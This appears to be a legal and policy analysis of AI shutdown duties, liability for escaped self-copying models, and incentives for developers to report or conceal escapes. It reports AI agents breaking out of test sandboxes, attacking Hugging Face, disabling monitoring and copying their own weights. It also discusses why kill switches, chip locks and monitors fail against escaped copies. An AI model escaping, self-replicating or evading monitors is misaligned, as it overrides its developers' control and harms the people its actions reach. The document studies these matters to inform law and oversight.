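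Lieu plans to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of 2026. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would set minimum federal standards that states could strengthen. This would leave California free to revive the shutdown duty from SB 1047.

The Senate has been less receptive. In September, Republican John Kennedy asked it to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). President Trump could also veto a bill. Giella recalls that he promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, but she describes AI as one of the few areas with bipartisan support.

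### Using a breach in a damages suit

The AI Kill Switch Act provides for fines and government lawsuits but does not mention suits by victims. Federal courts seldom allow private claims under a statute that does not provide for them. A victim could still sue for negligence under state law and rely on a breach of the Act under the doctrine of *negligence per se*. The court then adopts the Act's requirement as the standard of care, so she does not have to prove what a reasonable company would have done.

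In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy at night and killed the buggy's driver, who was traveling without the lights that New York law required. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that an unexcused failure to use the lights was negligence in itself, but that it affected liability only if it had contributed to the accident.

The statute must also aim to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a rule requiring pens for animals on board, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep into the sea. The claimant lost because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading.

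Suppose the federal bill became law and the developer in case A broke it by having no way to stop its model. The developer would argue that the law protects national security rather than individual patients, because it amends the Homeland Security Act. The injured patient could point to the bill's references to deaths and critical infrastructure. Her argument seems stronger, because a rogue system disabling a hospital is close to the standard example of the harm a kill switch is meant to prevent.

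In California, a court would then presume that the developer was negligent. The developer could rebut that presumption by showing that it did what a careful company trying to obey the law would have done. Some other states treat a breach as conclusive proof of negligence unless the defendant has an excuse, and others treat it only as evidence of negligence. If the developer repaired the switch within the 30-day grace period, it could argue that there was no violation.

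Causation would be harder to prove. Suppose the model took six hours to copy its weights to the rented server. If an alarm sounded after one hour, a working switch would probably have prevented the escape. If nobody noticed until the next day, the missing switch made no difference, and the patient would need to find another precaution the developer skipped.

The client in case C could prove causation more easily, because its extra instances depended on the developer's servers throughout. If they ran for ten hours and the developer learned of them after one, the client could attribute the other nine hours to the missing switch. But negligence per se only removes the need to prove carelessness, so the economic loss rule would probably still prevent the client from recovering its cloud bill.

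A patient could similarly argue under SB 53 that a false promise about shutdown should count as negligence per se, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework violates state law. A court might reply that the legislature wanted honest disclosure and left each company to choose its own precautions.

### Whether compliance is a defense

A developer with a working shutdown switch could still be negligent. US courts generally treat a safety statute as a minimum, so compliance is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof. If staff ignored an alarm for a week, a jury could find the company negligent even though it could have stopped the model at any moment. SB 1047 stated that its duties did not limit remedies under other laws. The legislative findings in *California SB 53* (2025) likewise state that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", which suggests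 that the legislature did not mean the bill's transparency rules to replace negligence law.

But federal law can override state claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a crash argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. The AI Kill Switch Act has no provision on whether it overrides state law, so a developer might use the same argument if DHS let companies choose how to build their switches. The argument should defeat only a claim that the company chose the wrong permitted design. A claim that it waited too long to use the switch would not conflict with the federal rule.

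If DHS issued an emergency order telling a developer to slow its model down and the model then injured someone, the victim could argue that the developer should have shut it off completely. Such an order would not normally forbid the developer from doing more, so obeying it would be a weak defense. The defense would be much stronger if DHS had ordered the developer to keep the model running because hospitals depended on it, or if a patient was hurt because DHS had ordered a shutdown.

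## Why a shutdown duty does not reach escaped copies

SB 1047 excluded copies that had left the developer's control, and the federal bill requires a company to be able to stop only its own technology. Better drafting could close part of this gap, but the larger obstacle is practical. *Control* over a copy can mean any of three things:

- a legal right over the machine it runs on;
- the technical power to stop the process;
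- knowledge that the copy exists.

A company that runs a model on its own servers normally has all three. Self-copying separates them.

| Case | Who has a legal right over the machine | Who can stop the copy | Who is likely to know about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: escape from a test | Hosting company | Hosting company | Perhaps nobody until it does harm |
| B: user tells an open-weight model to spread | Owners of the infected machines | Those owners | Perhaps the user, but not the developer |
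| C: extra instances in a client's cloud account | Client and its cloud provider | Developer, client and cloud provider | Developer, if it checks its traffic; client, when the bill arrives |
| D: strangers retrain the escaped copy | Whoever owns the machines the strangers use | Strangers and their hosts | Strangers |

In case C, the developer has no right to access the client's cloud account, but it can stop every instance by refusing to serve the model. This can work quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June 2026 export order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was disabling the two models concerned.

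The bookkeeping company is in a weaker position. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Reed Smith partner Monique Bhargava says that ordinary deployers lack the technical means to intervene in the models they use, and that some businesses now ask for shutdown powers in their contracts with AI vendors. Even the developer can stop only its own model, so the agent can carry on if its harness can send requests to a different one.

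The developer in case A may have a legal claim but no technical means of shutting the copy down. Its weights are probably a trade secret, and in extraordinary circumstances a US federal court can order the seizure of stolen trade secrets. But the developer would first have to find the server, and a US order may achieve little if the server is abroad. The developer in case B gave up any trade secret claim by publishing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that nobody can recall every downloaded copy. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies stored or posted elsewhere remain.

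A company can lack knowledge even when it has the other two kinds of control. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face at any time. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) reports that the model carried out tens of thousands of actions during the break-in. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Staff must now pause suspicious activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. These changes are encouraging, but OpenAI was judging its system against an incident it already understood. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

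### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that a shutdown duty cannot reach escaped copies runs as follows:

1. A duty can require only what the person who owes it can do.
2. Stopping a copy requires command of its machine or of something the copy needs from outside, such as a developer's servers.
3. An escaped copy runs on machines its developer does not command, and needs nothing its developer supplies.
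4. So the developer's duty ends when the copy escapes, which is when the danger begins.

Legislatures sometimes require what nobody can yet do. A California law required new semiautomatic pistols to stamp identifying marks on the cartridges they fired. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. California* (2018), gun manufacturers argued that nobody could make such a pistol, and they relied on a maxim in the state's Civil Code that the law never requires impossibilities. The state's Supreme Court held that impossibility may sometimes excuse a breach but does not allow a court to strike down the statute. For years, manufacturers added almost no new semiautomatic models to the list of handguns that dealers could sell in the state.

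A law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy of a model would probably discourage them from publishing weights, without giving anyone the power to stop a published model. A legislature can enact a duty that developers are unable to meet, but the duty can guide a developer only while the developer can still comply. The prospect of a fine may lead a developer to guard its weights more carefully, but once the weights are out of its control, a fine will not give it a way to shut down the copies.

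The premise about command is nearly true by definition, but it leaves open whose command is needed. The hosting company in case A can switch off the server, so the argument shows only that the developer cannot stop an escaped copy.

A copy with its own weights, software and computing power may need nothing from its developer. Another may still depend on passwords or payment accounts that it took from the developer and that the developer can cancel. Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to stop anything from a single request to a whole company's account. It should work well on agents inside systems that check those credentials, but it cannot affect a copy that has stopped using them.

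The conclusion also places the start of the danger too late. In every incident companies have disclosed so far, the models caused damage while their developers could still stop them. A shutdown duty would cover those incidents but not an escaped copy, which could do harm for much longer.

### Locks inside the weights or the chip

An escaped copy could be stopped without anyone controlling the computer it runs on if a means of stopping were built into the copy or the chip. The simplest version is an expiry date. The software that runs the model would normally check the date, but whoever holds the weights could run them with other software. A developer could instead train the model to stop working after a certain date, but the model would depend on its environment for the date, and further training could remove the behavior.

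Encryption offers somewhat more protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses methods that scramble a model's parameters so that only someone with a key can modify it, but describes them as early-stage and technically demanding. Encryption protects a stolen file better than a running system, which needs usable weights to work. If the copy in case A escaped with the key, encryption would make no difference.

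Expiry could still stop an unmodified copy that nobody was maintaining and that could not retrain itself. But it would also harm legitimate users. A hospital that had built its software on an open-weight model would lose the use of that model on the same day the worm stopped.

A lock built into a chip is stronger than one in a file because chips are much harder to change. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits into each AI chip. Each circuit has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the circuit receives a valid license, and falls with each operation. At zero, the circuit stops doing an essential job, such as routing data. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. The chips stop by default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach hidden machines with no internet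 connection.

However, the license covers the chip, not the model running on it. In case A, the hosting company would have a valid license, and the escaped copy would run under it like any other customer's software. The licensing authority could refuse the next renewal, which would be a real gain, but only once somebody had traced the copy. The chip would then stop when its current license ran out, perhaps within days, as would any other work on it. Petrie also designed the system mainly to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, whereas an escaped copy may need only a few. Anyone who stole the authority's signing keys could keep every chip running.

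*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) comes closer to a rule against self-copying. It proposes that the most capable models run only in approved installations, with hardware checks to prevent unauthorized replication. The checks could not stop weights from running on chips that lack them, and older chips will remain in use for years. Most secure computing environments today also rely on ordinary processors. Large models use graphics chips, which were on average about twelve times faster in tests that Gomes cites. Small models may escape such rules, since Anthropic's researchers ran one on Android TV boxes. Gomes accepts that no mechanism is invulnerable but compares hardware checks to door locks, which are worth having even though burglars sometimes get past them.

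Firmware, the software built into a device, could enforce licenses sooner than new circuits could. But according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), people with enough resources may be able to tamper with it.

To deactivate an escaped copy remotely, a developer would need a way to reach it. The developer could train a model to shut down when it received a secret message, but whoever controlled the copy's inputs could block the message, and retraining could remove the response. Anyone who learned the secret message could also shut down the model for people who relied on it.

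*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers the alternative of sending AI programs to hunt down a rogue system. Vermeer calls such programs speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. His other options are shutting down the internet and detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Covering the contiguous United States with strong enough pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Vermeer considers only a worldwide catastrophe, and concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable in one and that prevention is most important. For a single copy on a rented server, contacting the hosting company would be far more useful.

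### Three ways to draft the duty

A legislature could limit the duty to copies the developer controls. Companies can comply with such a rule, and regulators can test whether they do. The statute should define control as technical power. If control meant a legal right over the machine, the developer in case C could say that the instances were in somebody else's account. If control required knowledge of the copies, a company could avoid the duty by not looking for them.

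The California Legislature first tried a wider definition. A June 2024 draft covered copies on machines in the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or of anyone operating a large computing cluster. Read literally, the draft would have required a developer to be able to stop a copy on a big cloud company's machines, even though only the cloud company could switch those machines off.

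A legislature could instead make the duty absolute, so that the developer breaks the law whenever it cannot stop a copy. This would work like strict liability, except that the penalty would depend on how long the copy ran rather than on the harm it did. At $2 million a day, the federal bill's maximum for an ordinary violation, a developer would owe about $8 billion for a copy that escaped in June 2028 and was still running in May 2039.

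In the running example, containment that lowers the yearly risk by 0.8 percentage points would save the developer an average of 0.008 × $8 billion = $64 million a year in fines. That is eight times the average harm it prevents if an escape would do $1 billion of damage, but less than 2% if an escape would do $500 billion. The developer would pay as much for a copy sitting harmlessly on a forgotten server as for one that attacked hospitals. A daily fine would at least give the developer a reason to keep searching, but the developer could never be sure it had found the last copy, so nobody would know when the fines should stop. Strict liability for the harm itself seems better on all these points except the incentive to search for a copy that has done no harm yet.

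The third approach replaces the impossible duty with others that the developer can perform before or after an escape.

| Duty | When | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | Before | Cases A and D | Does nothing once a developer publishes them |
| Limit agents' credentials | Before | Cases A and C | Deployers choose many of the credentials |
| Keep logs that agents cannot alter | Before | Cases A and C | Records the developer's systems, not the copy's later activity |
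| Trace the copy | After | Cases A and D | Retraining makes a copy harder to recognize |
| Notify hosts | After | Cases A and D | Some hosts and countries may not cooperate |
| Help the authorities | After | Cases A, B and D | Depends on what the developer knows |

The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 already contained a duty of the first kind, requiring developers to protect against "inadvertent release or escape of the model weights". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends action at both stages. Governments should help protect weights, track computing resources and consider mandatory reporting, while developers should write and rehearse escalation plans. The paper emphasizes early detection because containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

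Duties that apply after an escape must therefore take effect quickly. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. In Palisade's experiment, an open-weight model spread to three more machines in less than three hours. If the number of copies doubled every two days, one copy would become about 180 by the fifteenth day. The company would send the report to DHS, not to hosts. It would have to notify the model's operators and users only after an emergency order, and a hospital that was unknowingly running a copy on its server might not count as either.

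A better rule would require the developer to warn the large cloud companies within a day of discovering an escape, and give it two more weeks to submit a full report. The early warning would contain mistakes, and a host might lose some time checking a few innocent customers, but that would do much less harm than letting the copy spread for two weeks.

### Giving up control to avoid the duty

If the duty to be able to shut down a model depends on control, a company can reduce that duty by giving up control. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 explicitly excluded models that people received under a license available to everyone without negotiation. A company that published its weights on standard terms would no longer have had to be able to shut those copies down, though it might still have had that duty for copies it licensed to a single bank under negotiated terms.

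The federal bill creates a similar incentive less directly. It covers only companies that offer their models through a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only published weights could argue that it had no duty. If the company also sold hosted access, it would need a shutdown switch for its own service but probably not for downloaded copies. The bill also exempts companies that provide a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

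This incentive is probably weak for the leading closed developers. A company that earns billions of dollars from selling access would not give its model away to avoid maintaining a switch it needs anyway. The incentive is stronger for a company that makes its money elsewhere, for instance from cloud computing, or that wants to end its obligations for a model it is about to retire. It would grow if the duty became more expensive, for example through mandatory audits or larger fines.

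DHS could respond by using its yearly update of the bill's definitions to cover publishers of weights, but that alone would require publishers to shut down copies they cannot control. It would make more sense to attach a separate duty to release, so that a company would have to show that releasing the weights was reasonably safe before doing so. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work on such models, but only at the right chokepoints. For a shutdown duty, the last chokepoint the developer controls is just before publication.

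One supporter of stricter checks before release is Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, which publishes weights itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint proposal from Z.ai and Concordia AI. It notes that many safety procedures depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. A publisher can do none of these once the weights are out, so the paper proposes lowering the capability levels that trigger concern for open-weight models.

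For self-copying, a release duty could require the developer to test whether the model can break into machines and install itself there, including after somebody has removed its safeguards. It could also require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for several months before publishing it. If customers' agents began to copy themselves during that time, the developer could still stop them. The delay would burden the developer and its users, but far less than a permanent ban on publishing would.

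Opponents have good reasons to resist going further. Open weights let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines and let security teams study a model without depending on its developer. Gomes argues that restrictions can push people toward unsupervised channels, where nobody can audit what they do. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That judgment seems too generous for self-copying. In Palisade's tests, only the open-weight models had access to their own weights, which shows that such a model has one fewer barrier to get past. The tests do not show that open-weight models are more inclined to escape, because the agents were following instructions.

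A release duty would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded. One of these is Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries. No duty imposed on Alibaba now could bring those copies back under its control.

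## Whether liability makes developers hide escapes

To warn cloud companies about an escaped copy, a developer has to admit that a model escaped, and victims learn from the admission whom to sue. In case A, the developer may be the only one who knows that its model got out. It can report the escape, or keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the copy.

### When silence is cheaper

Let R be what the developer pays after reporting, C what it pays if somebody traces the copy to it, and p the chance of that happening. A developer that considers only money reports the escape if

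R ≤ p × C

Suppose a developer is strictly liable for an escape and can pay in full. If it reports promptly, hosts switch the copies off early and the harm is $200 million. If it stays silent, the harm grows to $1 billion. Reporting is then less expensive for the developer only if the chance of detection is above 20%. At 30%, silence costs it an average of $300 million, so it reports. At 10%, silence costs it an average of $100 million, so it hides the escape and the harm grows by $800 million.

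Publicity can also cost the developer money, since customers may leave. If it costs $100 million whenever the escape becomes known, the chance of detection above which reporting is cheaper than hiding rises to about 27% ($300 million ÷ $1.1 billion). If the economic loss rule also limited victims to a fifth of their losses, the developer would owe $40 million after reporting or $200 million after being traced, and the threshold would rise to about 47% ($140 million ÷ $300 million). Limiting liability can therefore encourage concealment, because it reduces the extra damages for hiding but leaves the cost of publicity unchanged.

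Shavell and the economist Louis Kaplow studied one remedy in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). The government charges people who report themselves no more than they would expect to pay on average if they stayed silent, which here is $100 million. The discount does not weaken deterrence, because a developer with a 10% chance of detection already expected to pay only that much for an escape. Enforcers also save the cost of investigating those who come forward. With an escaped copy, the larger gain is the $800 million in harm that an early report prevents.

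A liability discount for developers that report escapes is hard to set because whoever sets it doesn't know how likely an escape is to be detected. A developer that faces $1 billion in liability and puts its chance of detection at 5% expects to pay $50 million on average if it stays silent, so it would turn down an offer to settle for $100 million. Developers need a larger discount to report escapes that are less likely to be detected.

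### Reasons not to look

A developer can report only the escapes it has noticed. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the law professor Jennifer Arlen showed that strict corporate liability can discourage companies from looking for their own employees' crimes. Looking for crimes deters some of them but also produces evidence against the company. If the second effect is stronger, a heavier penalty can lead the company to look less.

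The same can happen with AI agents. In the running example, a developer has a 1% chance each year of a harmful escape. Without good monitoring, outsiders trace 10% of escapes, so the developer expects to pay 1% × 10% × $1 billion = $1 million a year. Better monitoring would lower the chance of an escape to 0.75%, but its logs would raise the chance of detection to 40%. The developer would then report any escape and pay $200 million for it, which averages $1.5 million a year. Monitoring would cut the expected harm from $10 million a year to $1.5 million, but it would raise the developer's expected liability by $500,000 a year, so the developer would lose money by installing it even if it were free.

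The answer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1997 was a high default penalty, with separate reductions for monitoring, reporting and cooperating. A reduction for reporting alone would not be enough, because a company that does not monitor has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn of a similar problem in AI law. If a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company gains by doing them badly.

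### Strict liability compared with negligence

Under strict liability, a developer that reports an escape exposes itself to damages even if it was careful. Under negligence, a careful developer can report and probably pay nothing, but a careless one may give victims the evidence they lacked to prove negligence. The figures below extend the example to two kinds of developer.

| Rule and developer | Average payment after reporting | Average payment if traced | Reports if the chance of detection is at least |
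|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, any developer | $200 million | $1 billion | 20% |
| Negligence, careful developer | $20 million | $820 million | About 2% |
| Negligence, careless developer with poor records | $200 million | $400 million | 50% |

The careful developer runs a 10% risk that a jury will wrongly find its containment inadequate. If it hides the escape, its good records will show that it knew, and it will owe $800 million for the harm that a warning would have prevented. The careless developer's report would prove its fault. If it instead stays silent and deletes its logs, victims who trace the copy have only a 40% chance of proving that it was careless.

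Strict liability makes concealment more tempting for careful developers and less tempting for careless ones. Careless developers probably have more escapes, which favors strict liability on this point. This advantage would shrink if courts punished developers severely enough for deleting logs.

### Evidence from other fields

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered reduced fines to companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. A company that finds the violation some other way can get that part reduced by 75%. The agency can still take back any profit from the violation, and private victims can still sue.

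*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by Toffel and Short, compared facilities that reported themselves with others that did not. Those that reported later complied better, and regulators shifted inspections away from them. Companies chose whether to report, so part of the improvement may reflect other differences between those that did and those that did not.

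*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-audit policy with those that ordinary enforcement uncovered. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm. This evidence suggests that developers would readily report a brief sandbox breach in return for a lower fine, but it is weak evidence on whether they would report an escape that could cost them $200 million in damages.

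Aviation offers stronger protection. In 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain for a similar reason, but no national system existed to pass on the warning. NASA has run one since 1976. It takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others, and removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a license suspension. The system has received about two million reports.

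That total shows that people will report when it is safe, but not how many crashes their reports prevented, because there was no comparable country-sized group of pilots without the system. The protection also excludes accidents and crimes. An agent that escapes its test environment without harming anyone resembles a near miss, while the hospital attack in case A resembles a crash. Reports about AI would also be harder to keep anonymous, because so few companies develop frontier models.

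*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for reporting AI incidents, including security breaches. The aviation evidence suggests that such a hub could collect many reports of near misses, but that goodwill alone would not be enough to get developers to report expensive escapes.

### Who pays for a safe harbor

A *safe harbor* removes or reduces a sanction for those who meet a condition, such as prompt reporting. The next table again uses the example of the strictly liable developer with a 10% chance of detection. It assumes that a secret report does not help victims trace the copy, and that victims who know the copy's source but cannot use the report recover 40% of their losses on average.

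| Rule | Developer pays after reporting | Developer expects to pay by hiding | Choice | Average loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | $200 million | $100 million | Hide | $900 million |
| Waiver of a $1 million fine | $200 million | $100.1 million | Hide | $900 million |
| Damages capped at $90 million | $90 million | $100 million | Report | $110 million |
| Secret report | $20 million | $100 million | Report | $180 million |
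| Public report that courts cannot use | $80 million | $100 million | Report | $120 million |
| Triple damages for hiding | $200 million | $300 million | Report | None |

Waiving the fine costs the treasury a little and leaves victims' claims intact, but it does not change the developer's decision about whether to report. It would change that decision if the fine were more than $1 billion, because reporting would then save the developer a large sum.

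A cap on liability moves part of the loss to victims. As a group, they still do far better than if the developer had stayed silent, because the harm is much smaller. A victim who could have traced the copy without help does worse, and a public fund could make up the difference.

Secrecy is more troubling because the injured patient may not find out whom to sue, and other companies with the same weak test environment can't learn from the mistake. The government could reduce both problems by telling known victims who harmed them and sending other developers an anonymized technical summary.

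A bar on using reports in court hurts victims less if they can still obtain the underlying evidence. In US damages suits over air crashes, for example, litigants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. The equivalent for an escape would be to keep the developer's written explanation out of court but let victims obtain the developer's logs.

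Heavier sanctions for concealment fall on the developer that hid the escape, which makes them the fairest option on the list. California juries can already award punitive damages for fraud or malice, and knowingly concealing a dangerous escape might qualify. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In the example, punitive damages within that limit could make reporting worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least about 2%. At 1%, they would have to be 19 times the compensation. A developer that missed an escape could also be punished if a jury wrongly concluded that it had known.

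People who decide to conceal an incident can face personal penalties. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation.

### The reporting laws

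California and the EU each have rules in force, and two federal bills are before Congress. The four differ most in whether someone must be hurt before a developer has to report.

| Law | What must happen in an escape | Deadline | Protection for those who report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Usually a death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exempt from the state's public records law | $1 million per violation |
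| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days | Confidentiality | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The model gains unauthorized access to its weights outside structured testing | 15 days | Exempt from public records laws; credit for disclosing a violation | $2 million a day |
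| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Evidence that weights have left, or a credible attempt to steal them | 7 days, sooner if serious harm is imminent | Exempt from public records laws; courts and enforcers cannot use the report | $2 million a day |

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Stolen or escaped weights qualify if they lead to death or bodily injury. In case A, the copy could sit on a rented server for months before this part of the law required a report. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can qualify without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to produce that behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena.

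The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets the five-day deadline, starting when the developer learns that its model was involved. The code expressly includes "(self-)exfiltration" of weights. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, so the developer in case A might not have to report.

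The Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security, when setting a company's fine, to consider whether the company voluntarily disclosed the violation. This provision applies to violations of the Act, so it would not reduce the damages a company owed its victims. The bill would exempt nonpublic information from public records requests, but it would not stop a victim from obtaining a report through a court.

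Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, introduced a separate reporting bill in June 2026. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would also require developers to report attempts to evade oversight and near misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious. Nobody could use a report in a civil or criminal case against the company that submitted it, and governments could not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger.

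A victim could still win using information "obtained independently of the report". Logs that existed before the developer wrote its report should remain available, because the bill protects only material created solely for reporting. But the patient in case A has to know whose logs to ask for, and the bill does not require anyone to tell her. A duty to notify known victims would fix this, but it would make some developers more reluctant to report.

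Fines under these laws would change the 10% example by very different amounts. SB 53's maximum for one violation adds $100,000 to the expected cost of silence. With a fine of $2 million a day, a developer would have to hide an escape for 500 days before the possible fine reached $1 billion and silence became as expensive as reporting. A 3% fine on a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion, enough to make it report.

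All four deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, which again rewards weak monitoring. Starting them when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident would remove that reward.

### Employees who know

A developer that hides an escape is more likely to be caught if an employee might report it. If that possibility raised the chance of detection from 10% to 25%, the developer in the first example would do better to report the escape than to hide it.

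SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but only employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). An engineer who notices an odd payment to a cloud company may fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, so it may not protect someone who reports an escape that broke no law. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

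Whistleblower protection may not be enough for someone who risks a lucrative career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same share of SB 53's largest fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, probably too little to persuade a senior AI researcher to report an escape. A reward based on the penalty for hiding a large escape could be much higher, but it would also attract false alarms.

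Outsiders can also report, because SB 53 created a channel for the public as well as for companies (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Hugging Face could have used this channel in July 2026, but it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

The accounts from OpenAI and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give the following sequence.

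| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents carry out the main attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
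| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |
| July 28 | OpenAI discloses that its agents also used accounts on other services |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report; METR and Redwood Research publish their own 91-page analysis |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* describes the delay from the victim's side. By OpenAI's account, it took nine of those days to learn that its agents were responsible and went public the day after, so most of the delay was in detection. California's complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's timeline attributes the discovery to an internal alert.

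No California rule forced the disclosure. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think that exclusion might not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not provoke an attack on a real company. They think the hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

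The AI Incident Reporting Act might have mattered more in May than in July. If the bill had been law and covered these models, the unauthorized internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in late May could have counted as circumventing safeguards. A report would then have been due in early June, more than a month before the attack. OpenAI might have argued that a test provoked the behavior, but the bill excludes only behavior that a test was designed to elicit.

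OpenAI deserves credit for going public within a day and for giving METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, though Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the prompt its researchers had used. But the episode is a weak test of whether developers volunteer bad news, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. The chance of detection was probably well above 20%. An escape that nobody outside the company had noticed would be a much harder test of a developer's honesty.

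### What the lawsuits teach other developers

Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One company's disclosure can make the next one easier, because a second announcement attracts less attention and journalists have already started asking about breakouts. The lawsuits that followed may discourage further disclosures.

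California's complaint relies heavily on what OpenAI revealed, including the 80-plus losses of control and the October disclosure about agents disabling monitoring. Boone reports that the complaint also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, adds that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems. Each organization can use the warning to protect itself, but also learns from it whom it could sue.

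A cautious lawyer at a rival company might conclude that publishing less and not counting such incidents is safer. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

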